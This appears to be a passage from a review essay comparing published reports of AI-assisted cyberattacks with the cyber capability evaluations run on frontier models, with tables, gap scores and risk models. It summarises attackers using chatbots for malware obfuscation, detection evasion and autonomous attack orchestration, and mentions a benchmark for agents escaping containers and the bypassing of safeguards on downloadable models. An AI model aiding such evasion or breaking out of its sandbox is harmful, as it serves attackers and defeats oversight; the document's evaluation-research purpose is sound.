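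Zhuo and colleagues reviewed widely used security benchmarks and found that they did not cover command and control or exploit chaining. This is a fair criticism of the public benchmarks they list, which mostly test CTF challenges and finding and fixing flaws. But Google DeepMind's unpublished set included command and control challenges, and PACEbench had tasks that link several flaws before Zhuo and colleagues published their paper. The gap they found is partly a lack of testing and partly a lack of tests that outsiders can use.

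### Whole attacks and cloud systems

Testing of whole attacks has advanced the most since 2025. The review of 111 studies found that agents often completed individual stages but lost track of credentials, machines and routes between stages. On PentestEval, a benchmark the review cites, the success rate for complete attacks was 31%. Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with 3 for the strongest alternative.

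This variation suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Zero Energy results also show that general findings about agents can quickly become outdated, since two models that organisations could use in 2026 completed a long attack in every finished run.

Most of these attacks take place on networks that a company runs in its own building. Zero Energy has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual for a modern organisation. The review found little direct testing of cloud environments or of containers, the isolated packages in which much cloud software runs. AISI has begun to test containers with SandboxEscapeBench, a March 2026 benchmark that measures whether an agent can break out of one. In July its engineers also used models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud platform, but this was a security exercise, not a scored test of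 how well a model could attack a cloud platform.

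## Misuse and evaluations compared phase by phase

Comparing the misuse reports with the evaluations should show where hackers use models heavily but evaluators test little, but the reports categorize misuse differently. Google sorts it mainly by kill chain phase, Anthropic by ATT&CK tactic, and Microsoft and OpenAI by the kind of help a model gives. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a Paris Peace Forum white paper with contributions from security companies and Interpol, describes a similar problem across the industry. AI developers, firms that monitor networks and firms that protect individual computers each see only part of an attack, and their categories are hard to combine.

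### One activity in three systems

Suppose the group that attacked the turbine firm asks a chatbot to disguise its remote-access program so that antivirus software will not recognise it. The group does this before sending the email. An analyst would file the request differently in each system:

| System | Category for the request | What decides the category |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, version 18 | Defense evasion | The attacker's purpose |
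| Kill chain | Weaponization | The point in the attack at which the work happens |
| Microsoft's categories | Payload crafting, development or anomaly detection evasion | The kind of help the model gives |

Three labels on Microsoft's list could plausibly fit the request, because it involves the code an attack delivers, building malware and avoiding detection. OpenAI gave one Russian-speaking malware developer the labels for the code an attack delivers and for avoiding detection.

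If the firm's antivirus software catches the program a week after the break-in and the group has the chatbot disguise it again, the ATT&CK category stays the same. In the kill chain, the work now arguably belongs to installation, because the group is trying to keep its foothold. Rodriguez and colleagues place evasion, such as disabling security software and hiding network traffic, mainly in installation and in command and control. But in their published examples of misuse, they list adding encryption to malware under weaponization. Both placements are reasonable, since the kill chain has no phase for evasion.

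This difference in classification affects a large part of the data. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, 64.7% of accounts used Claude to obfuscate files or information. Most accounts were building tools, so a kill chain chart of the same accounts would probably put most of this work under weaponization and show no evasion. Someone comparing the two charts could mistake the difference in categories for a difference in how the attackers behaved.

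Evaluations have the same problem. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* counts tests of vulnerability exploitation under weaponization, whereas Google DeepMind gives exploitation its own phase. The paper also lists a benchmark for malware creation that tests a model's code with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. The scan results are also relevant to evasion, for which the paper lists no measure.

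Orchestration fits none of the three systems, but an analyst could record it next to the phase, using a scale of autonomy from the Paris Peace Forum. In *assistive* use, a person directs every step. In *agentic* use, the AI chains tasks and operates tools with partial autonomy, and in *fully autonomous* use, it works from start to finish without meaningful human involvement.

### Nine activities side by side

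The table below uses nine activities described in ordinary words, because no single system covers them all. The Microsoft and OpenAI column refers to Microsoft's five groups from 2024, the 32 examples in OpenAI's hacking cases from October 2024, and some individual cases. A blank cell means the companies have published no figure or named case that clearly belongs there.

| Activity | Microsoft and OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Current evaluations |
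|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 of 5 groups; 12 of 32 examples | 8 of 32 Gemini topics in January 2025; a search for targets before a phishing campaign | Part of the GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 campaigns | One of Google's key skills; ranges require exploration but rarely score it |
| Social engineering | 3 of 5 groups; 2 of 32 examples | Phishing research, personas and deceptive messages | Phishing was 44% of AI-assisted techniques for initial access | Fraud and persuasion tests, separate from the hacking tests |
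| Tool and malware development | All 5 groups asked for scripts; 7 of 32 examples | Rewriting public malware; research for a group's own malware | 67.3% of accounts | Part of a wider category in Google's key skills |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 1 of 5 groups; 5 of 32 examples | An exploit for an unknown flaw; thousands of prompts about published flaws | Exploiting vulnerabilities was 32% of AI-assisted techniques for initial access | FrontierCyber, ExploitBench, PACEbench and others |
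| Evasion | 1 of 5 groups; 2 of 32 examples | Filler code that disguised malware | 84.4% of accounts | Irregular scores it separately; a few other tests include security software |
| Persistence | Scripts that run when a user signs in | An Android program that used Gemini to keep itself running | Part of the GTG-20006 campaign | 5 of 111 studies in one review |
| Lateral movement | | One suspected Chinese group | 6.5% of accounts | Part of the 32 scored steps in The Last Ones; required in Zero Energy |
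| Data theft and impact | Scripts for sending out information; Android spyware | Malware that collected documents; thousands of stolen credentials | Exfiltration and impact were each 2.8% of observations | 4 of 32 techniques in Google DeepMind's 2025 set |
| Orchestration | One North Korean group linked several preparatory steps | Agents ran a credential theft campaign in under six hours | GTG-1002 and several cases in the September 2026 report | CyScenarioBench, The Last Ones and Zero Energy |

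The cells in a row measure different things, so they can't be added up. Microsoft chose its groups as examples, Google mostly describes notable cases, and Anthropic counts accounts or observations. When all three columns agree, as they do for malware development, that is more informative than any of the figures.

The cell for lateral movement is blank because Microsoft names no group or incident, though it may still have seen cases. Network security firms can observe lateral movement but, according to the Paris Peace Forum, cannot establish on their own that AI was involved. There is also no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related. Lateral movement with AI could therefore be more common than any of the three columns suggests.

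All four tested techniques in the data theft row move data out of a network. None involves destroying data or holding it for ransom, although Google and Anthropic have both reported AI-assisted ransomware.

### Four groups

The nine activities can be sorted by how much use the companies have observed and how much evaluators test:

| | Much testing | Little testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Much observed use** | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Social engineering, tool and malware development, reconnaissance, evasion |
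| **Little observed use** | Lateral movement, orchestration | Persistence, data theft and impact |

Vulnerability research and exploitation is the only activity that attackers often use models for and that evaluations often test. Attackers with very different levels of skill have used models for it, and more public tests score it than any other activity. The match is imperfect because some of the hardest tests measure whether a model can find unknown flaws, while attackers more commonly use models to exploit known ones. ExploitBench is closer to that more common use.

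Social engineering is the clearest example of a phase where attackers often use models but evaluations rarely test them. It appears in all three columns, but the main hacking evaluations either have no human target or do not describe one. Tests of fraud only partly fill the gap. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured whether models gave useful information to someone planning such crimes, and rated 88.5% of the responses low on actionability. This is reassuring about the advice the models gave when little effort was made to obtain it, but the test didn't measure how many people would believe a message written by a model, which is what a phishing group cares about.

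According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, academic studies from 2023 and mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than phishing written by people, while later research found that fully automated phishing could match human experts. So the gap is mainly in the tests that developers and institutes run on new models, and studies of older models are of limited help in judging what a new one adds.

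By contrast, few of the accounts that Anthropic studied used Claude for lateral movement, but both of AISI's company network ranges require it. Orchestration is probably in the same group, since most users in Anthropic's June study asked for help with separate tasks. But orchestration dominates the notable cases of autumn 2026 and may already be common enough to belong in the top row.

Persistence is the clearest example of an activity with little observed use and little testing. In 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* found AI-assisted persistence only in research papers. Google and Anthropic have since documented a few real cases. Persistence may also be more common among dangerous attackers than its low overall use suggests. Guru and colleagues found that several techniques were three to five times more common in the highest-risk accounts than overall. One was the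 use of web shells, programs left on a web server so that an intruder can return, which ATT&CK lists under persistence.

Two other placements depend on definitions. Evasion is on the right of the table because a test of evasion here has to include people who investigate alarms. It would move to the left if any test with security software counted. Data theft would move up if it included collecting files on a computer, which 55.9% of accounts used Claude to do. It is in the bottom row because exfiltration and impact, where the victim suffers the loss, were much rarer.

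### A simple gap score

A number can replace the words "much" and "little" if both sides use the same categories. A simple gap score for a phase is

*G* = *U* − *T*

where *U* is the phase's share of observed use and *T* is its share of tests. A positive score means that the phase has a larger share of the use than of the tests.

Two lists published by Google allow the calculation. GTIG's January 2025 report sorted 32 topics of Gemini misuse by kill chain phase, and two months later Rodriguez and colleagues sorted 32 tested techniques the same way. Reconnaissance has eight of the topics (25% of use) and five of the techniques (15.6% of tests). Its gap score, the share of use minus the share of tests, is 9.4 percentage points, the highest of the seven phases. Exploitation has four topics and eight techniques, which gives the lowest score, −12.5.

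These results agree with Google DeepMind's claim that evaluators favour exploitation and neglect reconnaissance, although the results cover only its own tests. They are also fragile. Each item on either list is worth 3.1 points, so the whole gap for reconnaissance comes from three items, and most of it would have disappeared if GTIG had merged a few similar topics.

A worse weakness is that the score treats all topics and techniques in a phase as the same kind of thing. Delivery has three topics and four techniques, so its score is −3.1, which suggests slightly too much testing. But GTIG's delivery topics include phishing, whereas the tested techniques are cross-site scripting, intercepting communications, gaining higher permissions and changing a system process. The score therefore misses the gap in testing for social engineering, which is the clearest gap in the comparison of nine activities.

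Shares can also mislead when the number of tests grows. If Google DeepMind added 32 exploitation techniques to its benchmark and changed nothing else, reconnaissance would fall from 5 of 32 techniques to 5 of 64, or 7.8%. Its gap score would rise from 9.4 to 17.2, even though the benchmark would test reconnaissance as well as before. Any gap score should therefore be accompanied by the number of tests in that phase and what they require.

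### Lateral movement counted three ways

Anthropic's data is more detailed than Google's list of topics, but the choice of what to count can greatly change a phase's rank. Lateral movement is the best example, because Guru and colleagues report three measures for it. The last column of the next table uses an invented figure of 5% for the share of tests that score lateral movement.

| Measure | Lateral movement | Compared with other tactics | Gap score if 5% of tests score it |
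|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.7% | Below impact, exfiltration and privilege escalation | −4.3 |
| Accounts | 6.5% | Far below defense evasion, at 84.4% | −2.0 or lower |
| Mean risk score | 56.4 | The strongest marker of a high-risk account | Not a share, so no score |

One account can use Claude for many tactics, so the percentages of accounts for the 14 tactics add up to far more than 100%. To get lateral movement's share, we divide its 6.5 by that sum. The sum is at least 215.8, because it includes 84.4 for defense evasion, at least 69 for resource development, at least 55.9 for collection and 6.5 for lateral movement itself. Lateral movement's share is therefore at most about 3%, and its gap score for accounts is at most about −2. Subtracting 5 directly from 6.5 would wrongly give a small positive gap.

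Lateral movement ranks first by mean risk, but counts of observations or accounts make it look like a minor use of AI, for which 5% of testing would be more than enough.

Weighting the observations by risk to combine the two results hardly changes the first one. Lateral movement's score of 56.4 is 1.2 times the average of 46.8, so weighting would raise its share from 0.7% of observations to only about 0.8%. Because the risk score has a maximum of 100, even the most dangerous account can count for little more than twice the average. If a successful intrusion does a thousand times as much harm as an unused script, the scale cannot reflect that difference.

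The high rank is also based on few accounts. Guru and colleagues found that fewer than 12 accounts used Claude with remote services such as SSH, which let a user control another computer over a network and are a common means of lateral movement. A few more or fewer bans could noticeably change the figures for that technique. The mean for all 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement is more stable.

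### Other published comparisons

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* contains the published analysis most similar to the comparison of nine activities. Based on a search of academic papers and incident reports, it rates AI's effect on each step of an attack at one of four levels: no demonstrated effect, demonstrated in research, demonstrated in real attacks, or used on a large scale in real attacks. In a separate table, it assesses how well existing benchmarks cover each step.

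They concluded that benchmarks were seriously limited in every area except vulnerability exploitation. They listed no way of measuring persistence or evasion, and described the benchmarks for the later steps as very limited in coverage and quality. For actual misuse, they rated attacks on people, including phishing, as already large-scale. These findings agree with the placement of exploitation, persistence and social engineering above.

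Their four levels measure how strong the evidence of use is, not how common the use is. One well-documented attack can move a step from "research" to "real attacks" even if no other attacker does the same. The researchers also rated the final step, actions on objectives, as having large-scale impact, but found limited evidence for several earlier steps. They attribute this to incident reports that disclose the damage without explaining how the attackers caused it. Using the ratings to judge where AI helps most would therefore overestimate its role at the end of an attack.

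Google DeepMind and this review agree that evasion and persistence are neglected phases. The two papers appeared within a month of each other in spring 2025, so neither reflects the 2026 ranges that simulate company networks. Some of the review's examples come from the five groups Microsoft reported on in 2024, so it agrees with the Microsoft and OpenAI column partly because they use the same cases.

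More recent work still finds incomplete coverage. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues recommended building new benchmarks from the attack steps in ATT&CK and the kill chain, with simulated systems for carrying them out. The security company Wiz has since tried to cover the whole attack lifecycle in one benchmark, CyberModelArena, which *SecRespond* (2026) describes as having five categories. CyberModelArena may fill part of the gap if those categories cover phishing and persistence, but researchers would also have to translate them to compare the benchmark with observed misuse.

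*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends mapping evaluations to ATT&CK to avoid concentrating on one class of attack. It proposes a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain factors and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives, rather than subtracting tests from use. For the turbine group's phishing email, a test could inform the probability that a model writes a convincing message, and misuse reports could inform the probability that attackers would use it that way. The network would combine both with information about the firm's defences to estimate the chance of harm.

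This has an advantage over a gap score, because use and testing are different kinds of evidence and a low value for one does not cancel a high value for the other. But it needs a lot of data, including incident data that hardly exists. Jackson and colleagues chose phishing as their worked example, but they warn that industry reports may overstate phishing and threats like it to increase demand for security products. The evidence of heavy use in social engineering is stronger because several AI companies have found it in their own records, though these companies have commercial interests too.

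The published comparisons disagree most about whether evaluations or evidence of misuse need more work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests are a poor guide to real-world risk unless researchers also analyse whether attackers adopt models and what harm could follow. The Paris Peace Forum considers capability testing better developed and sees the main shortage in evidence of misuse. It would assume that attackers use AI, and study what AI adds to their capabilities and what damage results. It planned to publish this assessment annually as the AI-Cyber Threat Index, starting in November 2026.

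## Whether observed misuse should decide what gets tested

Evaluators can't test everything. One way to choose is to follow the misuse records and test most where attackers use models most. Social engineering and evasion would then be near the top, because attackers use models heavily for both and evaluators do little testing of either.

### The case for following the records

Misuse records show what attackers want from a model, which evaluators otherwise have to guess. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that these guesses can be badly wrong. Companies had reported hackers asking chatbots ordinary technical questions, so the researchers wrote 100 such questions and put them to three leading models of 2024. They also used 40 openly malicious requests from an existing safety test. The models complied with 8 to 34% of the openly malicious requests and 90 to 99% of the technical questions, though only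 a third to a half of their answers to these questions were correct. The models are long out of date, but a developer who ran only the existing test would have thought that its model refused most attackers.

Records of misuse can also correct for evaluators' preference for tasks that a computer can score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, one made up of CTF challenges and the other of vulnerabilities in real software. Neither tests social engineering, so when an attack in its risk model began with a phishing email, the paper had to estimate AI's effect on that step from scores on hacking tasks.

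Lukošiūtė and Swanda also had this problem. They chose techniques partly because a program could check the answers. None of their 100 questions covers resource development, the ATT&CK tactic that includes writing malware, although most of the accounts in Anthropic's 2026 study used Claude for that.

They also give an earlier example of research that lost touch with what attackers do. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and more than 7,700 later works on such changes cite it. Yet in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of an attacker using the method to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask. The parallel is imperfect because hackers are known to use language models, but it shows that a field can study a threat for years without checking whether anyone poses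 it.

Defenders also benefit from tests of common methods, because they learn about attacks they already face. Jackson and colleagues argue that AI developers' risk thresholds focus on novel and extreme attacks and may miss gradual changes in ordinary ones. Among the thresholds they compared in January 2026, only Meta's mentioned large-scale fraud.

### Attackers that providers do not see

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no company oversees attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected more attackers to choose downloadable models if these kept up with commercial ones, because the safeguards on downloadable models are easier to bypass. Attackers who worry about detection have more reason to run their own model, so the records of observed misuse may overrepresent careless attackers.

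Security firms can fill part of this gap, as Google did by examining the PROMPTSTEAL malware. But this works best for the phases of an attack that leave traces on the victim's computers. If the turbine group used a private model to decide which engineers to approach, investigators would probably never find out.

Even among a provider's own users, the chance of detection can differ by phase of an attack. Suppose that 100 accounts ask for help with reconnaissance and the provider catches 10% of them, while 20 accounts ask for help with lateral movement and it catches 80%. The provider would record 10 accounts for reconnaissance and 16 for lateral movement, so lateral movement would look more common even though five times as many accounts asked for help with reconnaissance. These rates are invented and extreme, but lateral movement is plausibly easier to detect. A question about a firm's engineers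 could come from a recruiter, whereas few people have an innocent reason to try stolen passwords on one machine after another.

The provider could correct the figures by dividing each count by its detection rate, if it knew the rates. The correction would be least reliable for phases with low detection rates, which also need the most correction. For lateral movement, using a rate of 75% instead of 80% gives 21 accounts instead of 20. For reconnaissance, using 5% instead of 10% gives 200 accounts instead of 100.

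One way to estimate the rates is to have staff pose as attackers and see how many the safeguards catch. Another is to compare two sources of detection. Suppose automated safeguards find 40 accounts, outside tips lead to 20, and eight accounts are on both lists. The safeguards found eight of the 20 tipped accounts, or 40%. If they found the same share of all such accounts, the total would be about 100. This assumes the two sources work independently. If both tend to find the same clumsy attackers, the true total is higher.

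Some findings hold despite uneven detection. In Anthropic's study, only 6.5% of accounts used Claude for lateral movement. If lateral movement is easier to detect than other misuse, its true share is even smaller, so it is still true that few users ask for it.

### What little use can mean

A phase with few recorded cases may deserve a great deal of testing or very little, depending on why attackers do not use models there:

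| Reason for little use | What could change it | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse to help | Weaker safeguards, or an equally capable model without them | Test ability with the safeguards off, and test the safeguards separately |
| Models cannot do the task well | A more capable model | Test every new model |
| Attackers do not need the help | New defences, or a large fall in cost | Test less often |

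Refusals are the easiest of these to recognise because the provider still has the request. Over time, though, attackers may stop asking for things they expect a model to refuse, and then the logs will no longer show that demand.

Misuse records contain less evidence of what attackers want to do when they are unable to do it. Bengio and colleagues describe malware that depends on an outside AI service, which the provider can cut off by suspending the attacker's account. Malware with its own built-in model would not have this weakness, but in early 2026 models were too large for that to be practical. The lack of such malware in the records therefore did not show whether attackers wanted it.

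Evaluations can help explain why a type of misuse is rarely observed. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, crossed AISI's protected network, so inability no longer explains why few attackers use the best models for lateral movement. The models might refuse, or intruders might rely on the ordinary hacking tools they already have. In this case the test result helps interpret the low figure for observed misuse, which is a good reason not to let that figure decide whether to run the test.

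### Records of older models

Misuse records reflect the models that attackers had at the time, and models improve quickly. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, in May 2024, and Claude 4.5 solved 60% by December 2025. Even a careful summary of the evidence can go out of date within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range.

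Evaluations are supposed to give warning before attackers get a new capability, and records of past misuse cannot do this alone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda treat this as the main counterargument to their position. The argument is that if nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous, evaluators should test broadly and watch for surprises. They reply that researchers have to set priorities anyway, and that an incomplete risk analysis is better than none.

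Another reply is that attackers' needs change more slowly than models do, so an evaluator can test this year's model on activities from last year's records. Anthropic found that the most common techniques hardly changed between the two halves of its study, which suggests that a list of activities drawn from such records would stay useful for at least a year. But a list drawn from 2024 records would have missed orchestration, because nothing in them pointed to an operation like GTG-1002's.

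### Frequent use and uplift

Attackers may often use a model for a task even if it makes little difference to their results. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give phishing as an example. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group rose until March 2023 and then fell suddenly. The group attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. If a shortage of free domains can reduce phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not what held attackers back.

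They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test that rewards convincing emails would measure the wrong skill for those scammers. It would be a better test for a group that has only four engineers to deceive, like the one that attacked the turbine firm.

More recent totals are higher. Jackson and colleagues report 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But the comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so it cannot isolate the effect of language models.

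Bengio and colleagues explain why incident records rarely show that AI caused a change. A rise in attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated, and a report that an attacker used a model does not show what the attacker would have done without it. For example, the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7% in the period they examined, but they judged AI's contribution to data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary. Some attackers, however, would have been unlikely to act without AI.

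The conclusion that AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing depends on evidence of both ability and use. Models can clearly do the work, and several sources report attackers using them. This evidence does not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

An experiment can measure uplift more directly, but the result depends on what the system is compared with. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in fully automated, personalised phishing emails, the same rate as for human experts' emails and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. Such a system would greatly help a novice who had been sending ordinary phishing emails, but would only save an expert time. Misuse records cannot measure uplift, but researchers can use them to decide which kind of attacker should be the baseline.

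### Rival views of what to prepare for

People who design evaluations also disagree about which attackers matter. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale. Such attackers would need models that automate their actual methods, not just a coding assistant. On this view, the typical banned account, whose owner wants help with a piece of malware, is a poor guide to what needs testing, and evaluations should prioritize long attacks on realistic networks.

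Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, chose attack types by how common they are, how much harm they do and how much AI is likely to help. Their list includes phishing, even if no single phishing email causes a catastrophe. Both companies look for bottlenecks, but they differ mainly on which attackers' bottlenecks to look for.

Zhuo and colleagues worry about a different attacker, one who wants money, has too little labour and does not care which victims pay. Such an attacker can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. Suppose an agent breaks into 1% of small firms, each attempt costs $5 and each success brings in $2,000. Ten thousand attempts would cost $50,000 and bring in $200,000. An evaluator who gave the same agent ten attempts at one such firm would have a 90% chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the model could not do the task.

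OpenAI's expectation concerns catastrophes, which are too rare for misuse records to confirm or refute it. It would be too narrow a guide to all cyber evaluations. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that lone individuals had adopted GTG-1002's methods, so attackers no longer had to be advanced to automate most of an operation. The frequency of misuse is much better evidence for harm spread over many small victims.

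### Risk models that use both kinds of evidence

Instead of choosing between misuse records and test results, researchers can put both into a model of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack as

*harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Evaluations mainly help estimate an attack's chance of success, while misuse records could help estimate the numbers of attackers and attempts. In one study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each of these factors, and the damage caused, for a single scenario. They disagreed much more about the damage and the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success, so better misuse records would help where expert judgement is weakest.

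The model doesn't yet use the records in this way. It starts from a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI, then assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of an AI model whose safeguards don't hinder them. Its results therefore don't estimate how many of these attackers have adopted AI today.

It also treats each necessary step as either a success or a failure, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 33% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 90% increases that to 59%, so modest help in several phases can add up. The calculation leaves out partial successes, such as stealing half of the files.

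Across the nine scenarios, the estimates suggest that AI helps most with three ATT&CK tactics: execution, initial access and impact. Impact made up only 2.8% of the observations in Anthropic's study, so AI might still help attackers a great deal with a tactic they seldom ask about. The evidence for this is thin, since most of the estimates came from simulated experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

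The Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues propose could include actual use as one of its factors. Their phishing network is only an illustration, but invented numbers for the turbine group show how one would work:

| Factor | Where the evidence would come from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group has a model write the email | Misuse records | 60% |
| An email by the model is convincing | Evaluations | 80% |
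| An email by the group itself is convincing | Studies of attacks without AI | 40% |
| The email gets past the firm's filter | Data from defenders | 30% |
| An engineer opens a convincing email | Experiments with people | 25% |
| An engineer opens an unconvincing email | Experiments with people | 5% |

The email is convincing with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. An engineer who receives it opens it with a probability of 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.05, or 17.8%. The filter lets only 30% of emails through, so the group's overall chance of success is about 5.3%, compared with 3.9% without any model.

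The network can also be used to infer from an attack's outcome whether AI was involved. If an engineer opens the email, the probability that a model wrote it rises only from 60% to 71%. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence of AI's involvement, even when AI improves the attacker's chances.

These calculations need numbers that mostly do not exist. Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn an evaluation score into a probability, and a model that passes 80% of the tasks in a phishing test will not necessarily convince 80% of engineers. Where data is missing, they would use expert estimates and weight each one as a set number of observations. An estimate of 30% with a weight of ten counts the same as seeing something happen in three of ten cases. If researchers then observe it in 20 of 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%.

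Those real cases may be a biased sample. A network based on the 10 reconnaissance accounts and 16 lateral movement accounts would repeat the provider's mistake unless it included a separate factor for the chance of detection in each phase. Researchers would also have to revise the network's structure regularly, because one designed around the chatbot misuse of 2024 could not have represented orchestration.

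If the network's numbers were accurate enough, researchers could also use it to choose tests, by varying each factor within its plausible range to see which one changes the result most. In the turbine example, raising the quality of the model's emails from 80% to 95% increases the group's chance of success from 5.3% to 5.9%, while doubling the share of emails that get past the filter increases it to 10.7%. If both changes were equally plausible, testing whether AI-written emails get past filters would be more useful than testing again how well models write them, regardless of how many attackers use models to write emails.
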